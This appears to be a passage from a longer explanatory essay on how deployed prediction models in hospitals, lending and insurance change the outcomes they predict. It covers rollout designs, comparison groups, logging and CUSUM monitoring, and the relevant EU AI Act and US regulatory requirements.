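An insurer has claims records for everyone it covers, and it pays for its own mistakes, so it has a reason to investigate them. That reason is weaker when overcharging one driver offsets undercharging another, as with the two monitored drivers, because the insurer's total income still matches its costs.

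In hospitals, doctors often have knowledge that software developers lack. Any doctor knows that treatment changes who survives, and medical knowledge made the asthma rule in the pneumonia project look suspicious. A developer who receives the records without a doctor's help may have no reason to question them. Developers who take the same software from one field to another are therefore the most likely to lack the knowledge they need.

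Someone who knows about an effect may still be unable to predict its size. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that gives driving licences to teenagers according to their predicted risk of an accident. Families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, and the teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe drivers and take more risks. Wang and colleagues consider such consequences "easy to imagine". If they are right, ignorance can't fully explain why organisations deploy systems like this. But the state can't work out how many families will move or how many more crashes there will be by imagining these consequences or by testing the system on held-out data.

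There is little direct evidence about what developers know. The 18 engineers in Shankar and colleagues' study worked on products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars, and the group is too small and varied to support many conclusions about lenders or hospitals. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) is based on interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, but it covers the engineering changes needed to turn a prototype into a product. In its trial interviews, people understood the word "deployment" differently. Neither study was designed to find out how the public responds to predictions, so an engineer who didn't mention the subject may still have known about it. There seems to be no comparable study of actuaries.

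Wang and colleagues examined more systems but did not study their developers. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they chose eight especially consequential uses of prediction. They found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections, which include distribution shift and strategic behaviour, applied to each use. This shows that the problems are widespread among prominent systems, but the developers may have foreseen them and gone ahead anyway.

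A more direct study could show credit modellers, actuaries and hospital developers the past records from the braking example and the model's excellent test results, then ask whether they would approve the discount. Those who approved it without asking why hard brakers crash more would be missing the effect. Others might ask for a trial but say their employer would never pay for one, and better training would do little to help them.

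## Finding and limiting the effects once a system is in use

Past records can't show how people will respond to a model, so an organisation has to use the model to find out. If it plans the rollout carefully, it can separate the model's effects from other changes happening at the same time. The easiest way to begin is to run the model without showing anyone its predictions.

### Silent running

In *silent running*, the model scores real patients or applicants as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores and go on deciding as before. Once the outcomes are known, the team compares them with the predictions. A hospital that had done this with Epic's sepsis model could have learned, before any nurse had to answer an alert, that the model missed most cases. Silent running also catches broken data feeds and changes in the population since the training records ended.

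A trial that hides the model's scores from staff and applicants or patients can't detect any effect of the model, because a hidden score doesn't change anyone's care or behaviour. It estimates the hidden model's risk on fresh data gathered under the current system, written Risk(θ, D(φ)) in the notation of performative risk. The main drawback is the wait for outcomes. A hospital has most of them within weeks, but a lender may wait two years for defaults.

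The team can then start acting on some of the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes an algorithm called OP-AB, which runs an intervention test on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether predictions alter outcomes. Another version repeats the test, because the answer may change over time. If the answer is yes, the team knows it has a problem to measure, but not how large the effect is or whether it helps anyone.

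### Rolling out the model in random order

A health system with 20 emergency departments can rarely install a tool in all of them on the same day. If it chooses the order at random, the departments still waiting become a comparison group at little extra cost. Statisticians call this design a *stepped wedge* when departments switch over in several steps until all of them have the tool.

Suppose the hospital system gives a triage model to 10 departments in January and to the other 10 in July. Until July, the model also runs in the second group and records which patients it would have flagged, but staff don't see the results. Each group sees 10,000 patients every six months, and the model flags 1,000 of them.

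| Patients who seriously deteriorate | Departments given the model in January | Departments still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| July to December, before either group has it | 400 | 400 |
| January to June, all patients | 420 | 500 |
| January to June, the 1,000 flagged patients | 110 | 200 |
| January to June, the other 9,000 | 310 | 300 |

Deteriorations rose from 400 to 420 in the first group and from 400 to 500 in the waiting departments, which did not have the model. A bad flu season may have caused the rise and presumably affected both groups, so the model seems to have prevented about 80 cases. A team that looked only at the first group might conclude that the model did harm.

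The silent scores also allow a comparison among flagged patients, of whom 20% deteriorated without the model's help and 11% with it. The other patients did slightly worse where the model was in use, possibly because staff attended to flagged patients first. However, a difference of 10 could easily be due to chance.

The American study of an AI triage tool could more easily have separated the tool's effect from the pandemic's if departments had received the tool in random order and been compared with those still waiting for it, but the study covered only three departments.

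Even 20 departments may be too few. If all the patients were independent of one another, the margin of error on the 80 prevented cases would be about 58 either way. But patients in the same department share its staff and its local outbreaks. The usual correction divides the number of patients by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients in each department and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between departments. With 1,000 patients per department and a ρ of only 0.002, the divisor is 3. Each group's 10,000 patients then provide as much information as 3,300 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 100, so the trial can't rule out that the model did nothing.

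Doubling the length of the trial would raise the 3,300 to only about 4,000, while doubling the number of departments would raise it to about 6,700. Comparing each department with its own past as well as with the others makes the estimate more precise, because it removes some of the lasting differences between departments.

A lender can avoid this problem by assigning individual applicants to the old or the new model at random. It then has thousands of independent cases and can measure how a new interest rate affects repayment. But it will miss most of the effect on who applies, because people decide whether to apply before the lender assigns them to a group. To measure that effect, it has to switch whole branches or regions to the new model and let people there find out about the new prices.

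### Where a random comparison fails

Comparing people served with and without a model gives the wrong result if the model also affects the group without it. Suppose two groups of bank branches each lend to 1,000 applicants, 8% of whom default. One group adopts a model that refuses 100 of its applicants, 20 of whom would have defaulted, and its default rate falls to 6.7%. But 50 of those refused then borrow from the other branches, where 10 of them default and the rate rises to 8.6%. By comparing the two groups, the bank measures a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, but the true reduction at the branches with the model is 1.3 points.

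The bank could reduce this *spillover* by randomising regions instead of neighbouring branches, and could check how many people applied in both groups. A health system faces a similar problem if doctors work shifts at several hospitals and carry habits between them, or if ambulances start going to the hospital with the shorter queue.

Some effects appear only after a trial has ended. In a stepped rollout, the bank loses its comparison group once every branch has the model, and this may happen before most of the defaults occur. Staff also need time to decide how far to trust a score. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues discuss this in a 2024 paper on hospital models, *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, using the example of TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis. Clinicians' willingness to engage with TREWS depended on their earlier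 experience of it, so a trial that covers only the first few months may measure its effect before people have learned to rely on it or to ignore it.

Experiments in emergency care also face ethical limits. Patients are often too ill to consent. Installing a model in a random order is easy to defend while nobody knows whether it helps and the hospital can't install it everywhere at once. It becomes much harder to defend once there is good evidence of benefit. Feng and colleagues cite such evidence for TREWS, from research in which it reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to get antibiotics.

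A hospital that can't withhold a model may still be able to learn from its decision rule. If staff treat everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are almost the same, but only those at 10.1% get the treatment, so a clear difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity* design. Duarte and Fonseca similarly compared borrowers on either side of the 14-day limit for credit checks.

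Retraining complicates the design because the outcomes of earlier patients influence the treatment of later ones, and standard methods assume that patients don't affect one another in this way. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a patient with a 12% risk who would get treatment early in a study, when the threshold is 10%, but not later, when it has risen to 15%. The paper's method compares patients whose relevant predicted risks, including some hypothetical ones, are alike, so that the changing threshold no longer distorts the result.

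Comparing patients just above and just below the threshold withholds no treatment beyond what the decision rule already withholds, but it gives little information about patients far from the threshold. It also measures the effect of a recommendation to treat, which staff may not follow, and it is valid only if nobody adjusts a patient's data to push the score over the threshold.

### Keeping a comparison group

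An organisation can detect slow effects by leaving a small random group on the old decision rule when everyone else moves to the new one. Suppose a lender has 100,000 applicants a year and earns $20 more per applicant with its new model. Keeping 5% of applicants on the old rule costs $100,000 a year. If half of those 5,000 people get loans and 8% of them default, the lender knows the default rate under the old rule to within about one percentage point. It can then tell whether a rise in defaults under the new model comes from the model or from the economy.

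Random loan approvals serve a different purpose, which is to let the lender observe outcomes for people whom both rules would refuse. An insurer can get a comparison group of unmonitored drivers from a pilot study of the monitoring effect.

A lender can't use a comparison group to measure effects on the whole market. If a rival responds to the lender's new prices by improving its own offers, it may take safe customers from both groups, and the difference between the groups won't show that loss.

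In the triage example, the model prevented 80 deteriorations among 10,000 patients, so keeping 500 patients without it would mean about four more deteriorating every six months. Few hospitals could justify that indefinitely. They could more easily justify randomising care for patients close to the threshold, if doctors were unsure whether faster treatment helped those patients.

### Recording the action as well as the prediction

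A team can't distinguish a warning that staff didn't act on from one that led to treatment unless it records what staff did. For each prediction, a useful log includes the features at that moment, the model version, the score, the threshold, what staff did and when, and the eventual outcome, including deaths and admissions elsewhere. If the decision was partly random, the log also needs to include the probability of each action so that the team can reweight the records later.

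Storing a log costs little, but the staff time needed to fill it in is expensive. A nurse who has to explain every departure from the recommended triage level may start accepting the recommendation to save effort. The log would then be more complete but contain less of the nurse's own judgment. A hospital can reduce this risk by taking treatment times from its existing records and asking for reasons in only a random sample of cases.

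### Why untreated patients can mislead

With such a log, a hospital might try to check its model using only the patients who got standard care, since the extra treatment hasn't altered their outcomes. Feng and colleagues explain that this can go wrong because, when staff act on the score, most patients who get only standard care have low predicted risk. The makeup of this group also changes as staff trust the score more or less.

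Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk if untreated for each of 1,000 patients and a 5% risk for each of another 9,000. Staff treat 10% of the low-risk patients throughout. They treat half of the high-risk patients at first, but 90% as they come to trust the model. A new virus then raises the high-risk group's risk if untreated to 50%, while the model still predicts 30%.

| | Untreated high-risk patients | Untreated low-risk patients | Average squared error among the untreated |
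|---|---|---|---|
| Staff treat half of the high-risk group | 500 | 8,100 | 0.057 |
| Staff treat 90% of it | 100 | 8,100 | 0.049 |
| The virus arrives | 100 | 8,100 | 0.050 |

The model seems to improve as trust in it grows, although it hasn't changed. When it then becomes badly wrong about the patients in most danger, its average error barely changes. If no patients were treated, the same failure would raise the average error from 0.064 to 0.072.

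Statisticians can try to correct for the changing mix by giving more weight to the few high-risk patients who go untreated. But they need to know each patient's chance of treatment, which changes with how much staff trust the model. There are also fewer of these untreated patients when the model is better and staff rely on it more.

Feng and colleagues instead propose checking the model separately at each level of predicted risk. In the example, bad outcomes among the 100 untreated high-risk patients rise from about 30 to about 50, which is hard to miss however many low-risk patients there are.

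This works under either of two assumptions. Write q for the predicted risk and Y(0) for the outcome a patient would have under standard care. *Conditional exchangeability* means that, among patients with the same q, the treated and untreated would have fared equally well without the treatment:

average Y(0) for everyone at q = average outcome for the untreated at q

It holds if staff decide using only the score. If they also consider, say, the patient's age, the hospital can check each age group separately. It fails if doctors notice something that isn't in the records, such as how ill a patient looks.

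The other assumption, *time-constant selection bias*, allows for hidden reasons as long as their effect stays the same:

average Y(0) for everyone at q − average outcome for the untreated at q = h(q)

where h(q) may differ between levels of risk but not over time. For example, doctors may leave untreated only the high-risk patients who look well, so that 22% of them have a bad outcome instead of 30%. If the figure later rises to 42%, the hospital can conclude that the whole group's risk has risen by 20 points, even though it doesn't know the size of the original gap. But if doctors become better at picking out the patients who will be fine, the gap grows and may hide a real increase in risk.

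Feng and colleagues combine this with a *CUSUM* chart, a method that adds up small errors until they are too large to be chance. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The hospital uses an initial group of patients to estimate how the model performs when it is working normally.
2. For each new untreated patient, it calculates y − p, where y is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 otherwise, and p is the risk expected from the records so far.
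3. After each patient, it adds up these differences over every possible run of recent patients and takes the largest total, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.
4. It raises an alarm if that total exceeds a limit. A computer sets the limit by simulating many sets of outcomes in which nothing has changed, so that false alarms occur no more often than the hospital has chosen.

The hospital considers every possible run because it doesn't know when a change began. The limits also adjust to the patients who remain untreated, so the method can still work when trust changes.

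In simulations, Feng and colleagues' new method usually detected problems sooner than competing methods. The method that reweights patients never detected the problem when clinicians trusted the model highly. High trust generally slowed the new method too, because it left few untreated high-risk patients whose outcomes could reveal a mistake. If staff treat all high-risk patients, as in the asthma example, the new method has no usable data and the hospital needs a comparison group.

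Feng and colleagues also tried the method on records of 2,434 surgical patients at UCSF, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained the model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 and simulated monitoring it from December 2019. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible reasons include a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients during the pandemic, and the effects of the virus itself. When they retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, the chart raised no alarm and the model's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

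This is a modest test because both AUCs are close to the 0.5 of random guessing, nobody knows when the original model began to fail, and Feng and colleagues had to assume that doctors had no relevant hidden reasons for giving the drugs. A hospital can use the method to decide when to investigate, but not to identify what caused the change.

### Retraining on outcomes and actions together

In the triage example, 11% of the flagged patients deteriorated where the model was in use. A model retrained in the ordinary way would learn that figure and, as Fybish and Susnjak warn, underestimate the risk of future patients who don't get the faster treatment.

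The hospital can avoid this by including the action a in the model. The model then estimates P(y | x, a), the chance of outcome y for a patient with features x if the hospital takes action a, instead of P(y | x). For the flagged patients, it would estimate a risk of 20% with ordinary care and 11% with faster treatment. The hospital can keep using the 20% to identify patients who need attention, and use the nine-point difference to measure how much faster treatment helps them. Similarly, a lender could estimate default at each interest rate, and an insurer could estimate claims with and without monitoring.

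This requires records of similar people under each action, which the waiting departments provide in the example. Without them, any estimate of what would have happened is a guess, and it can be badly wrong if people were treated for a reason the records don't show. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, marking the patients whose care a model had changed did not fully restore the next model's performance. Estimating several risks also takes more data than estimating one. Feng and colleagues note that many hospital models predict outcomes only under standard care, because that is simpler than modelling every possible treatment.

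### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra requirements on *high-risk* systems. Annex III, point 5 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists credit scoring, emergency patient triage, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not car insurance. The credit-scoring entry excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so it wouldn't cover the bank model that learned to treat every application it had blocked as fraud.

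If a high-risk system continues to learn after sale, the Act requires its developer to design it to minimize feedback loops, described as "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and to deal with any that remain (*Article 15*, European Commission online guide to the Act).

The EU AI Act's duty on biased outputs covers only some of the changes a model causes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the duty as aimed at online learning, where a system keeps updating itself in use. A bank that trains a replacement model every two years may therefore fall outside it, although its refusals also shape the next training set. Nolte and colleagues argue that a more general duty in the same article, to perform consistently throughout the system's life, may still apply to models trained only once. The first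 duty is also limited to biased outputs. A correct triage score that saves the patient is hardly biased, but it still changes the label from which the next model learns.

*Article 72* requires an AI system's provider, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Under Article 26, the bank or hospital that uses the system must monitor its operation and, where relevant, inform the provider. These duties could help developers see feedback that divided responsibility hides from them. But neither article requires a comparison group, and a provider that tracked only AUC would have seen it rise for the harmful radiotherapy model.

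Providers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Logs deleted after six months can't be used to link a loan decision to a default two years later. Banks must keep the logs as part of their records under financial law, which may set a longer period.

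These duties don't yet bind the listed uses in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, including Article 15, the logging duty and the duties of users. It doesn't explicitly postpone Article 72, on monitoring, which is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists Article 72 as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But the rule that classifies a credit-scoring model as high-risk and the requirements that the monitoring is meant to check don't apply until December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans.

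The Act will cover a high-risk system already in use on 2 December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that refits an old formula to new records every year could argue that the formula's design hasn't changed, even though this kind of retraining creates a feedback loop.

The amendment also lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The permission also covers systems that aren't high-risk, so a car insurer could use it, but it doesn't require anyone to look for bias.

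### What American rules require

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring whether it still performs as expected when clients, products or market conditions change. A bank that followed this advice would probably notice if its borrowers became riskier. But the guidance doesn't mention that the model may have caused the change, and comparing predictions with outcomes leaves out everyone the bank refused.

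The guidance is also voluntary. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI.

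States regulate most American insurance. In December 2023, the national association of state insurance regulators adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, and many states have since issued versions of it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for managing AI and should check models for drift, a decline in performance as the data in use diverge from the training data. These checks could reveal some effects of an insurer's own pricing, but the bulletin doesn't specifically require insurers to find out whether their models caused the drift.

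In December 2024, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that use AI. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes how it will modify a model, how it will test each new version and what risks the changes might bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The guidance addresses planned changes to the model, not changes the model causes in patients' outcomes. Four of the six researchers who developed Feng and colleagues' monitoring method work at the FDA, which also helped to fund it, but their paper doesn't represent the agency's official views. A manufacturer could include their method or a lasting comparison group in its plan, although the guidance doesn't specifically require either.
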